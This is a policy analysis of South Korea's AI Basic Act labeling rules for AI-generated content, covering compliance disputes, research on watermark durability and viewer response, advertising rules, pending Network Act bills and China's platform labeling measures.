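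Little detail has been published about what the large services changed. Sina's *South Korea's AI Regulations Formally Take Effect* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that Naver, Kakao, the telecom companies SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, and the AI developer Upstage had made arrangements for safety management and labeling. It doesn't name any products or describe any labels, so it doesn't show whether Naver, for instance, added anything to its download screens. Google's Gemini mark and OpenAI's Sora logo may help both companies comply, but they were in use before January 2026, so they are not evidence of changes made for Korea.

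### What the help desk figures show

The Ministry's help desk opened on January 22, 2026, the day the duties began. Its staff include experts from the AI Safety Institute and the National Information Society Agency (MLex, *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect*, 2026). By late September it had received 461 online consultations (Cho Byeo-ri, *Gaps in Interpretation Throughout the AI Basic Act*, 2026). Transparency was the most common subject, with 212 consultations (46%), followed by high-impact AI with 117 (25%).

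The figures show that Article 31 raised more questions than any other part of the Act, and that companies were still asking about it eight months after it took effect. This is partly because far more companies offer a chatbot or an image tool than run a system that screens loan applicants, so the large share of questions doesn't prove that the transparency rules are worse written than the others.

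The figures also do not show how many companies were confused, because they count consultations, and one company could account for several. They leave out companies that asked a law firm instead or never learned that the duties applied. The 212 consultations over eight months average about 26 a month for the whole country. This could mean that most operators understood the rules or that most were waiting for the grace period to end.

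The transparency total also combines different kinds of questions. A café owner asking where to put a chatbot notice counts the same as a video company asking whether a computer-rendered face is a deepfake output. Cho does not break the total down into advance notice, ordinary labels and deepfake labels, or give monthly figures that would show whether the questions were declining. Some of the 117 questions about high-impact AI may also concern transparency, because companies that run high-impact systems must give users advance notice too.

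### The notice that comes with an invisible label

Operators that rely on an invisible label must also add a one-time notice. Cho reports criticism that this requirement makes invisible labels practically unusable.

For an ordinary image service, that overstates the problem. The operator has to take two steps instead of one, but the customer only reads a line in the download window and still gets a picture without a logo.

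The complaint is stronger where there is no download window. Some services send pictures automatically from one company's server to another's, perhaps 5,000 product drawings overnight, and nobody is watching when they arrive. The operator could send a line of text with each file, but it is doubtful that this counts as notice if nobody reads it. A notice on the customer's account page might be more useful, though it fits less well with the Guideline, which ties the notice to the download.

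For audio on a device with no screen, the operator can only give the notice by speaking it. A spoken notice at the start of a recording is already an accepted label that people can perceive. Adding an invisible watermark does nothing more for the operator's compliance, so the critics are right that the invisible option has lost its advantage in this case.

An unnamed legal expert quoted by Cho attributes the confusion to the Act, which makes operators responsible for labeling but does not distinguish visible from invisible methods. The Decree makes that distinction, so the government could drop the notice by amending the Decree, without a vote in the Assembly.

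### Which company in the chain should label

The same expert argues that the labeling duty should fall on the companies that develop AI models, rather than those that build services on them, because the developers can embed invisible watermarks. At present, a start-up whose writing app runs on OpenAI's model has to label the app's output.

Jeong Won-jun, a researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, says it can be unclear how far each company's responsibility extends when a single piece of content passes through a model developer, a company that resells access to the model, an app, an advertiser and a platform (Kim Mi-jeong, 2026, *EU Spells Out AI Act Transparency*).

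The developer's advantage in marking output depends on the type of output. A watermark that works by favoring certain words has to be added while the model is choosing them, so an app that receives finished text cannot add one. Images are easier because the app can write metadata, add a logo or use a watermarking tool such as MarkAny's after the model has finished.

The app also knows things that the developer does not, such as whether the customer is looking at the picture on a screen or saving it, and which notices she has seen. It may also undo the developer's work. If the app adds a caption to a picture that carries a signed provenance record, only the app can add the new signed entry that keeps the record valid. The expert's proposal would therefore work for the hidden mark, but somebody who deals with the customer would still have to handle the notice and any visible label. (One of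 the bills before the Assembly divides the duty roughly this way.)

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, has a similar complaint. On October 29, 2026, it announced that it had sent the Ministry 19 requests for changes to the Act. According to Park Dong-hae's *Regulating Even In-House AI?* (2026), a report in the newspaper Busan Ilbo, the federation objects that the Act places the same duties, such as notice and labeling, on developers and service companies, and wants those duties divided by role.

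For high-impact AI, Lee Keun-woo explains, the Decree lets a service company rely on the required risk-management, explanation and user-protection measures its developer has taken, provided the company has not significantly changed the system's function. He describes no such rule for labels. A service company that wants to rely on its supplier's watermark should have the supplier promise the watermark in the contract, and should check that the mark is still there after its own software has resized or converted the file.

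Lee Keun-woo also describes how the Ministry distinguishes service companies from developers. A company that adds prompts and a search of its own documents to a general-purpose model will probably remain a service company, while one that retrains the model to assess loans may become a developer. The distinction doesn't currently affect labeling because both types have the same labeling duty.

### Which AI tools and outputs count

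#### Prediction tools

The federation also worries that the Act's definition of generative AI is too broad, because it covers "other outputs" besides text, sound, images and video. It says this could include software that produces a score or a probability. A shop that recommends shoes would then have to tell customers in advance that it uses generative AI and label each recommendation. The federation wants the definition limited to AI meant for making content such as text, images and video.

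The Act's definition of generative AI probably doesn't cover a model that gives a customer a 72% chance of buying shoes. The definition requires a system to imitate the structure of its input data, which such a model doesn't do in any ordinary sense, and the outputs it lists as examples are all kinds of content. But it also includes "other outputs" without stating a limit, so a cautious legal department can't rule out a reading that covers predictions. The Ministry could settle most of the doubt by adding one example to the Guideline.

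#### Tools shared within a corporate group

The exemption for internal use is hard to apply to corporate groups. Park Dong-hae reports that companies increasingly build AI tools and share them with affiliates, which are legally separate companies. If a holding company builds a drafting assistant and seven subsidiaries use it, the holding company may count as providing a service to seven outside users. The federation wants the Ministry to treat such sharing as internal use, provided the group meets security and management conditions and the AI is not high-impact.

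The request is reasonable because the people who see the notices would be employees whose own group supplied the tool. The problem is also fairly easy to avoid. A logo in the tool, a message at login and an automatic entry in each exported document's metadata would meet most of the duty, and a line in the export window would serve as the one-time notice.

#### Corrections and human rewriting

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, considers the exemption for obvious AI use the most urgent thing to clarify. According to Kim Mi-jeong, Kang says the exemption's practical scope is unclear. Kang wants the government to list exempt uses, such as translation, spelling and grammar corrections, and minor changes of style. She also asks for more examples of what is and is not a deepfake.

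Minor AI assistance doesn't fit the exemption for "apparent" AI use very well. If a language model corrects three commas in a customer's letter, readers can't tell from the letter that AI was used. The better reason for leaving out the label is that the customer wrote the letter, so a separate exemption for minor assistance would be clearer.

The July article on Sina lists, among the industry's open disputes, whether AI output still needs a label after a person has revised it. For example, a customer might ask a writing service for a 1,000-word speech and replace 900 of the words with her own. When she exports the document, the service has to decide whether it is still AI output. Labeling it would mislead readers about who wrote the speech, but if the service exempts edited documents, another customer could remove a label by changing a few words.

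The accounts of the Guideline give no percentage at which AI output becomes a person's own work, and a percentage would be easy to game. For now, the service could use a more accurate label, such as "Drafted with AI and edited by the user", which discloses the use of AI without implying that AI wrote the whole speech.

### Game screenshots

Whether game screenshots and recordings need labels is also unclear. Jeong Ho-seon, the Hwawoo lawyer who recommended a general notice and internal logs instead, told the August seminar that these would give a studio a sufficient legal defense, according to Mun.

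This is a law firm's advice to potential clients, and neither the Ministry nor a court has to accept it. Lee Seung-hoon, who chairs the Game Content Rating Board, also took part in the seminar, but Mun reports that he spoke about foreign companies' local representatives, so his presence does not give the advice official backing.

A log can help a studio prove which assets AI made and when, for example if the Ministry asks whether the studio recorded a character's voice before release or generated it during play. But a log can't replace a label on the exported file, because a friend who receives the player's clip never sees the log.

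The difficulty is limited to games that generate content while people play. Jeong says a studio that uses AI tools only to draw concept art or write quest text may be a user, in which case there is no question about labeling its screenshots.

Foreign studios also got a clearer explanation of when they need a local representative. Hwawoo's lawyers said the 10 billion won threshold applies to revenue from AI services in Korea, and the 1 trillion won threshold to worldwide revenue. On that reading, a foreign company with $8 million in worldwide AI revenue would not meet the 10 billion won threshold if little of that revenue came from Korea.

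### Reports that the law took effect in July 2026

Some companies may have wondered in July whether the rules had changed again. On July 21, the Sina article reported that the Enforcement Decree and related rules, which included labeling, had formally taken effect that day. Five days later, another article on the portal, *South Korea Implements the World's First AI Basic Act* (2026), reported that the Act had come fully into force on July 22.

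Both are wrong about the labeling duties, which had applied since January 22. A set of amendments took effect on July 21. The Assembly passed them on December 30, 2025, and the government promulgated them on January 20, 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *Draft Amendment to the AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree* (2026). Some parts, such as the reorganization of the national AI strategy committee, applied from January 22. The rest had to wait for a revised Decree, which the Ministry published in draft on May 21. The government approved it on July 14, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

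The July changes mainly promote the use of AI:

- Public bodies give certain AI products and services priority when they buy, and a new procedure confirms which ones qualify.
- The groups that count as "AI-vulnerable", and whose views policymakers must take into account, now include job seekers, farmers, fishers, women returning to work after a career break, and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region.
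- The government gains further ways to support AI start-ups and to help people with the cost of AI services.

None of this changes Article 31 or the labeling methods, so a company that labeled its output correctly in June had nothing to change in July. Four weeks after the amendments took effect, Lee Kwang-wook described the same notice and labeling rules as before. In November, Lee Keun-woo still cited the internal-use exemption under its original number, Article 23(4) of the Decree.

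Lee Kwang-wook notes that the new confirmation procedure is separate from asking the Ministry whether a system is high-impact, though companies could confuse the two. Qualifying for priority in public purchasing also does not necessarily mean that the Ministry has approved a company's labels.

### How the Ministry has responded

The Ministry has mostly responded by preparing broader changes. In March 2026, less than two months after the duties began, it set up a study group that met 49 times to draw up a plan for improving the Act. The Ministry was due to present the plan at a public hearing in December, according to *Labels on AI Output Leave a Gap in Platforms' Responsibility* (Hong Ji-hu, 2026). The plan mainly concerns whom the Act should bind. That could help with the disputes over model developers and shared in-house tools, but it would not by itself remove the one-time notice or define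 how much human editing is enough.

In the meantime, companies have had to rely on the Guideline that the Ministry revised in January and on answers from the help desk. An answer to one company does little to help its competitors unless the Ministry publishes it. If even a few dozen of the 212 transparency questions covered the same points, publishing anonymized questions and answers would probably have resolved more doubts than replying privately.

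There is no sign so far that the Ministry has enforced the labeling rules. Neither Cho's September account nor Lee Keun-woo's November one mentions an investigation or corrective order over a missing label. This is weak evidence that there were none, since the Ministry could investigate a serious case without announcing it. Without a published decision, companies and others outside the Ministry don't know how faint a logo can be and still meet the rules, or whether a hidden label would be enough on a borderline picture.

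The grace period can end as early as January 22, 2027, only weeks after a December hearing, and any change to the Act itself would still have to pass the Assembly. Unless the Ministry extends the grace period, companies could face enforcement of rules that the Ministry is already planning to rewrite.

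## Whether labels survive sharing and whether viewers notice them

A company can follow the Transparency Guideline exactly and still not inform the public. A label helps only if it stays with the file as people repost it, and if viewers notice it and take it into account. Researchers and journalists have tested whether labels meet these conditions, but the experiments on viewers used American and European participants, so Korean viewers may respond differently.

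### Metadata and social media uploads

Metadata is probably the cheapest label the Enforcement Decree accepts, and it is easily lost. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with a Sora video that carried a signed C2PA record naming OpenAI. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

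A file can lose its record even earlier, when the user saves it. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that a Sora video kept its record when saved with the download button but not when saved another way. An operator that labels files only when users press its download or share buttons would miss such copies.

A platform can read a hidden signal in an uploaded file and show viewers its own label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested five platforms for this in October 2025 and March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with realistic images and videos from ten AI tools.

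| Test | What the testers uploaded | What the platforms labeled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% of items on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, in 59 uploads | 36 (61%) |

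Platforms seem to be improving, but the tests used different tools and platforms, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Results also vary within a single platform. In March, YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the news industry standards body IPTC, but YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video in the September test.

The choice of tool made a large difference to whether platforms labeled a file. In September, they labeled Google's Gemini files in all seven uploads but files from Kling AI, a Chinese generator, in only one of seven. Both tools added metadata and a visible mark, but Gemini also added a signed record and an invisible watermark. This suggests the Decree should not treat plain metadata and a robust watermark as equivalent.

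### How well invisible watermarks hold up

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again from the platforms, the files had lost most of their provenance signals and kept only those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read.

Laboratory tests also show that good watermarks survive routine handling. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research, gives Google's SynthID a detection rate above 99% after common edits to images, and lists another watermark that survives printing and rephotographing. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports a test of PixelSeal, Meta's open watermark, which hides a 256-bit code in a picture. The detector still found the mark in every sample after heavy compression or added noise. But noise damaged the code, and in the worst case the detector read only about 157 of the 256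 bits correctly, when guessing would give about 128. That is enough to detect the mark, but far too few to read the code reliably.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), the largest comparison, reports less reassuring results. It tested openly available watermarks alongside fingerprints, which identify a copy by matching its features against a registry. Together, the two methods identified 69% of the copies in one set of altered images.

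In the same study, the standard detector for TrustMark, one of the open watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. At those rates, a platform that scanned a million human-made photographs would wrongly flag 59,000 to 153,000 of them. It could avoid most of these errors by checking for a specific code, but only if it knew the code in advance. The Decree sets no standard for false alarms.

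These figures concern ordinary processing, not deliberate removal. The security survey concludes that no watermark is safe from a determined person who knows how the system works. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone can also forge a watermark so that a detector wrongly links a file to another file's history.

Access to detectors has improved. In February 2025, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* reported that only trusted parties could read the industry watermarks known at the time. By September 2026, Google and OpenAI both offered free detection tools. But viewers still have to suspect a picture, choose the right company's tool and upload the file. This supports the Guideline's rule against accepting hidden labels on deepfake output.

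### The case for and against visible labels

Park wants Korea to drop mandatory visible watermarks because anyone can remove them by cropping an image or trimming a clip. He considers invisible watermarks more effective, though still immature. He would have developers add them and platforms detect them under self-regulation. BSA also opposes the mandate, arguing that visible watermarks are easy to remove and create a false sense of security.

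He is right that removal is easy. The Washington Post reported that online services for erasing the Sora logo appeared after OpenAI launched the app. Some evidence also suggests that visible marks currently add little. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 social media posts and found 141 that AI or 3D software had generated. Only 31 had a visible mark or written disclosure in the picture, and 25 of those also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. That left six posts whose only disclosure was in the picture. But the researchers could not tell how many files had started out with a mark, and many of the tools may never have added one, so the count does not show how well a rule requiring a logo throughout every realistic video would work.

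The best argument for visible labels is that they do not depend on a platform. A hidden label informs viewers only if the platform detects it and displays a notice. In the September uploads, 15 of the 17 files carried detectable signals and nobody had tried to remove them, yet platforms labeled only 61% of the uploads. They did worse with real posts, labeling only 14 (33%) of the 43 deepfakes that the researchers found by searching for subjects such as war and floods. Park's scheme would rely on the same kind of voluntary cooperation that produced these results.

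Visible and hidden labels also fail in different circumstances. A screenshot keeps the logo but loses the signed record. An invisible watermark may still be readable after cropping removes the logo. People who forward a video usually have no reason to remove the logo, so it can inform many viewers even if it does not stop a fraudster.

Park's criticism therefore supports adding an invisible watermark more than it supports dropping the logo. The Korean rule requires only the logo for deepfake video, so a compliant video can have nothing left to detect once someone crops out the logo.

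### Whether viewers notice a label

A label that survives sharing can still be easy to miss. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in descriptions that viewers had to open.

Of the 31 posts with a disclosure in the picture, 14 had only a small Gemini logo in the corner, which the researchers doubted an average user would understand. Park reports that the Guideline recognizes the Gemini and Sora logos as valid visible labels. But a viewer who has never heard of Gemini won't know what its star logo means, so a product logo without the words "AI-generated" fits poorly with the Act's requirement that users can "clearly recognize" the content's origin.

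Some evidence supports the Decree's condition about users' age and physical circumstances. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which visually impaired people struggled to use visual signs that content was AI-made, partly because the signs were poorly or inconsistently designed.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,579 Americans each saw a post with a misleading AI image, either with or without a label. Across all the wordings tested, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

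A plain "AI-Generated" label, the kind closest to what Korea requires, had a smaller effect, lowering belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw that label would rank at about the 44th percentile of belief among those who saw no label. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was made by AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI label did not significantly affect whether people said they would share the post in either experiment.

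Article 31 requires operators to disclose how content was made but not whether it is misleading. These results suggest that this kind of disclosure makes people somewhat more skeptical but does little to slow the spread of a false post.

Warnings also leave some of a video's influence intact. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, people watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe and rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average ratings were:

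- 2.14 for the deepfake with no warning;
- 0.62 for the deepfake after a warning that this video was fake; and
- −0.29 for a control video in which background noise covered the confession.

The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with one, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. Some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession. But the official was fictional, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. A full text warning before a video is also much harder to miss than a corner logo, so a logo would probably reduce a deepfake's influence less.

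A general warning that deepfakes exist reduced the guilt rating for the fake video about as much, to 0.73. But participants who saw the warning were much less sure that the video was fake. The warning also appeared to make people doubt a genuine video, since the average guilt rating for the real confession fell from 2.18 to 1.49. This supports the Korean requirement to label the deepfake itself instead of relying on a general notice about AI.

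### Side effects on unlabeled and honest content

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels with 1,354 participants from the United States and the EU, who each judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. At those rates, if 1,000 people saw such a post, a label would lead about 28 more of them to reject the claim, and 151 would still believe it.

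Participants who saw labels were also slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none. They were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabeled photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labeled AI images. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim was true, and to have continued doing so when the researchers deliberately mislabeled a third of the posts. Even so, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

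Earlier research on credibility warnings found a similar "implied truth effect", in which people find unmarked items more credible because others carry a warning. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. However, Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found no such effect for text headlines, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note.

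This result is awkward for Korea because its rules guarantee a mixture of marked and unmarked content. If the public learns that the law requires a logo on realistic AI video, some people may assume that a video without one is real. The Ministry could reduce this risk by telling viewers that an unlabeled video may still be AI-generated, but research on explaining labeling policies suggests that this would not eliminate the risk.

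#### Text and creative work

Labels also lower trust in accurate text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed this with a nationally representative sample of British adults, though the label had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted labeled headlines even when they were true or human-written, because readers assumed AI had produced the whole article. These findings weaken the case for using one label for every AI-assisted document under Article 31(2) and support more precise wording when a person did much of the writing.

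Creators' fear that labels will reduce the value of their work has some indirect support. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a text experiment in which people felt more negative about creators, and less satisfied, when they believed AI was involved. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement with AI-labeled content could decline. But the Wittenberg experiments found little effect on intended sharing or liking. Together, these findings give some support to the Act's discreet labels for art, but none concerns the price of an illustration or film, so they do not show that a visible label lowers a work's market value.

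### Content that never had a label

Some AI content is never labeled. Developers of open-weight models let others download and run them. When someone runs one on her own computer, no company adds a logo to the output, and the Korean rules don't require her to add one. If the developer supplies labeling software with the model, she can leave it out. BSA says model developers can rarely mark output from applications that other companies build, and that people who make malicious deepfakes will not label them voluntarily.

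In 2025, the developer version of Sora added neither the logo nor the C2PA record, according to The Washington Post. An app built on it would have had to add its own label, and that duty is hard to enforce against a small foreign company.

#### What detection software can do

Detection software that looks for signs of AI in the picture or sound itself could in principle find this content, but the Post reported in 2025 that such tools had proved unreliable and that platforms had not widely adopted them. Detectors trained on some generators often fail on new ones, a persistent problem that Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe. General chatbots are not a substitute. The Decoder reported that in a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ChatGPT failed to recognize most videos made with OpenAI's own Sora as AI-generated.

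YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, the share of videos with labels rose sharply for uploads from July onward. The system may have caused the increase, but more AI uploads or more disclosure by creators could also explain it. YouTube lets creators remove labels that this system applies, but not those based on more reliable signals, so it evidently expects the system to make some mistakes.

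People cannot reliably recognize AI content on their own either. The same researchers, all experienced with AI content, found no clear signs of AI in five posts that turned out to have platform labels. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) concluded that a warning does not help people spot a video's flaws themselves, so its success may depend on whether they trust whoever issued it.

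The Ministry depends less on detection when it checks a known service, because an official can generate a video, download it and look for the logo. Weak detection matters much more when an anonymous video is already circulating without a label, because the Ministry may be unable to tell which tool made the video, or whether the operator failed to add a label or a user removed it.

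## Proposals to bind advertisers and platforms

The AI Basic Act does not require an advertiser to label a video of a fake doctor that it makes with a video generator, nor does it require a social platform that shows the video to a million people to label it. If the generator's label disappears before the video reaches viewers, the Ministry cannot take action against anyone under the Act.

Officials were working on this gap before the Act passed. In September 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Nakao AI Content to Get 'Tags'* reported that the Korea Communications Commission, then the broadcasting and internet regulator, wanted to amend the Network Act, Korea's main law on online services. The amendment would have required people uploading photos or videos to Naver blogs or KakaoTalk chats to confirm whether AI had made them. The industry asked for more time to prepare. Officials revived the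 plan in December 2025 because of advertising.

### Fake doctors and the government's plan

Advertisers on social media increasingly use AI-made people who look like real doctors or professors to recommend health supplements, cosmetics and medical services, as Shin & Kim noted in April 2026. In *Mandatory "AI Doctor" Labels May Prove Empty Words*, the columnist Kim Hyeong-bae (2026) admits that he watched a calm doctor in a white coat recommend a supplement on his phone and believed the advice until he learned that the doctor did not exist.

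On December 10, 2025, after a meeting chaired by Prime Minister Kim Min-seok, the government announced that it would require labels on AI-made advertisements. According to Kim Tong-Hyung (2025), in *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads*, officials were especially worried about older people, who struggle to recognize AI content. They also planned to:

- make platforms responsible for ensuring that advertisers comply;
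- review suspect advertisements within 24 hours, and block harmful ones in an emergency before the review is complete; and
- make people who knowingly spread false information online liable for up to five times the losses they cause.

The government's figures show that illegal online advertising is a large problem, but not how much of it comes from AI, because they cover every kind of illegal advertisement, including false claims typed under ordinary photographs. The food and drug ministry found about 59,000 illegal online advertisements for food and medicines in 2023, more than 96,700 in 2024, and 68,950 in the first nine months of 2025. The monthly average was about 7,700 in 2025, slightly below the 2024 average of about 8,100.

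### What advertisers must already do

Two other agencies have since acted under their own laws, without waiting for the Network Act. The first was the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. Since June 1, 2026, its endorsement guidelines have required advertisers to disclose AI-made "virtual persons", according to Chambers' *KFTC Amends Regulations and Guidelines on AI-Related Advertising*. A blog post must carry the disclosure in its title or opening lines. In a photo or video, words such as "Virtual Person" must appear near the figure for as long as it is visible.

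This is stricter than the Ministry's Transparency Guideline, which accepts a generator's product logo. An advertiser that leaves a small Gemini star in the corner of a video still has to add the text beside the pharmacist, because viewers can't tell from the logo that she is AI-generated.

A disclosure doesn't make the advertisement's claims lawful. If an AI-made customer presents before-and-after pictures of a treatment she never had, the advertisement can still be deceptive. The guidelines cover only endorsements and testimonials, so a resort that advertises with a synthetic picture of its beach doesn't need a "Virtual Person" label.

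The food and drug ministry went further and banned AI-generated experts, even labeled ones, from advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics. The ban takes effect in stages from November 27, 2026, and violators face having their business, or their advertising and sales, suspended, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026). Advertisers of other products, such as mattresses, may therefore still use AI-generated experts if they label them.

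A ban is easier to justify for health products than for most other uses of AI. A warning doesn't remove all of a deepfake's influence, so a patient who half-believes a labeled fake doctor may still take the wrong medicine. But the ban and the Fair Trade Commission's rule both target advertisers, and neither requires platforms to preserve labels on ordinary posts.

### The Network Act bills

Cho In-cheol, a Democratic Party lawmaker on the science and ICT committee, proposed an amendment to the Network Act in the week the AI Basic Act took effect. Digital Today reports that it would introduce three rules on labels:

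1. Anyone who produces or edits AI-generated content and posts it must label it.
2. Users must not remove or damage the labels without authority.
3. Platforms must maintain and manage the labels.

Shin & Kim describe a Network Act bill that would impose labeling duties on "ad publishers", but the first rule in Cho's bill is much wider. It would end the exemption for the YouTuber who posts a Sora video, whether or not anyone paid her. The customer who downloaded the passport video would have to keep its logo, or add a label if it had none. The labeling duty would probably not apply to someone who only reposted the video, because he would not have produced or edited it, but he would not be allowed to crop out the logo.

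The bill would also cover pictures that people make with open-weight models on their own computers, which the AI Basic Act does not require anyone to label. This is its clearest advantage over the current rules, but it works only if the person who posts the picture is honest or easy to trace.

Under the government's December plan, people would declare AI use when they upload a photo or video, and platforms would have to tell them how, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads... Introducing 'AI-Generated Content Labeling System'*. Someone selling pills with a fake doctor is unlikely to declare it. The duty could still help the authorities act against that seller, because they would need to prove only that AI made the doctor, which is easier than proving that the pills don't work.

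Cho's bill would allow faster action on content that raises serious concern about harm to life or property. If the food and drug ministry, the Fair Trade Commission or another agency asked, the media regulator could request temporary measures from a platform before the usual review committee had considered the case. A companion bill would let the committee review false AI advertisements for medicines, cosmetics and medical devices in writing, without waiting for a meeting.

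#### Penalties and status

Digital Today does not mention a fine for a poster who omits a label or a platform that fails to preserve one. The fivefold damages in the government's plan apply to people who knowingly spread false information, so they would not cover a truthful AI advertisement that lacks a label.

The government missed its target of revising the Network Act in the first quarter of 2026. Another bill, number 2219336, on preserving AI labels, reached the National Assembly on June 18. Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation in *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels* and classifies it as covering AI developers, messaging services and platforms where users post content. Covering messaging services matters because a video in Korea can reach thousands of people through group chats without appearing on a public page.

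On October 12, the media regulator still described AI labels as something it would introduce, according to Choi Da-hyeon's (2026) report on its annual parliamentary audit, *Kim Jong-cheol: "Secure Algorithm Transparency"*. There is no sign that the Assembly had passed either labeling bill by early December. The duties on posters and platforms therefore remain proposals, while the narrower advertising rules are in force.

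### The November forum: which law should bind platforms?

Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology, media and telecoms group at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), told a public forum on AI law in Seoul on November 16 that the AI Basic Act doesn't clearly require social media and streaming platforms to keep labels on AI output. Because one company adds the label and another controls whether it stays, she wants legislation to specify each company's responsibilities. She argued that the platforms' duty should go in a separate law instead of an amendment to the Act, Hong Ji-hu reports.

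The structure of the AI Basic Act supports her, because its duties apply to businesses that provide AI. The Assembly would have to define a new kind of regulated company or broaden the term "AI business operator" to cover platforms that only host other people's videos. The Network Act already regulates online services and the people who post on them.

The drawback is that two regulators would be responsible for one label. The Ministry might accept an invisible watermark on a cartoon that the media regulator expects to carry a visible notice. A new law would need to use the AI Basic Act's definitions, or at least state which kinds of label platforms must preserve and which they must show to viewers.

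A duty to preserve labels would also have little effect on the de-aged film, which can lawfully reach the streaming platform unlabeled. Cho's proposed duty on people who post AI content might cover the production company, but only if uploading a film to a streaming service counts as posting.

### The media regulator's plans

The Korea Media and Communications Commission, which replaced the Korea Communications Commission in 2025, is working on a broader AI user protection law. A 2025 guide from Chambers described an early version with mandatory labels, different rules for different types of AI, and a right to request an explanation.

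Ryu Sin-hwan, one of the regulator's commissioners, presented the current plan for an AI User Protection Act on September 11, 2026. *Media Regulator Pursues "AI User Protection Act"* (Park Jun-ho, 2026) reports that the law would cover AI services offered over information networks and give people rights to refuse AI and to demand explanations. *Media Regulator to Create an "AI User Protection Act"* (Park Su-hyeong, 2026) also lists rights to access AI services and to control the information people give those services. The regulator would leave innovation largely to self-regulation and keep binding rules for areas where AI could harm users or violate their fundamental rights.

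On the same day, Edaily's *Platforms' Duties to Grow* (2026) reported that the regulator wanted to extend AI labeling from content generation to distribution through portals and platforms. The requirement could go into the user protection law or the Network Act. The Network Act seems the better place, because the user protection law is about AI services, which fits a chatbot better than a video site hosting a file made elsewhere.

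As of mid-November, the regulator planned to set out the main issues and collect opinions on them in late November or early December. It also plans guidelines for early 2027 on protecting people who use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as purchases on a user's behalf. Hong gives no date for submitting the user protection law to the Assembly, so the AI Basic Act's grace period may end before companies see a bill.

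### China's rules for platforms

China already does much of what the Korean bills propose. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require AI services to put visible or audible labels on content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. A platform then has to check the metadata of what people upload. What it must do next depends on the evidence:

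- If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no hidden label but the person posting declares that AI made the content, the platform says it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI output.

In each case the platform also writes its own name or code into the file's metadata, which can help investigators trace how the content spread. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check how it labels that content.

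The measures also require people who post AI content to declare it, and they ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label. An AI service can supply a file without a visible label if the customer asks, but it must first make clear that the customer is responsible for labeling, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

| Who | Korea's AI Basic Act | Cho's bill | China's measures |
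|---|---|---|---|
| Company that provides the AI | Must label output | Leaves this to the AI Basic Act | Must add hidden labels, and visible or audible ones where content could confuse people |
| Person who posts AI content | No duty | Must label content they made or edited | Must declare it |
| Platform | No duty | Must maintain and manage labels | Must check files and show a notice |
| Person who removes a label | No penalty | Prohibited | Prohibited if malicious |

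The measures set no fines of their own, and authorities punish violations under other Chinese laws. Large platforms such as WeChat, Douyin and Weibo introduced ways to declare AI content around the time the rules took effect. This is evidence that platforms can build such tools quickly, but it gives little indication of how many undeclared videos they miss or how many human-made ones they mark as suspected AI.

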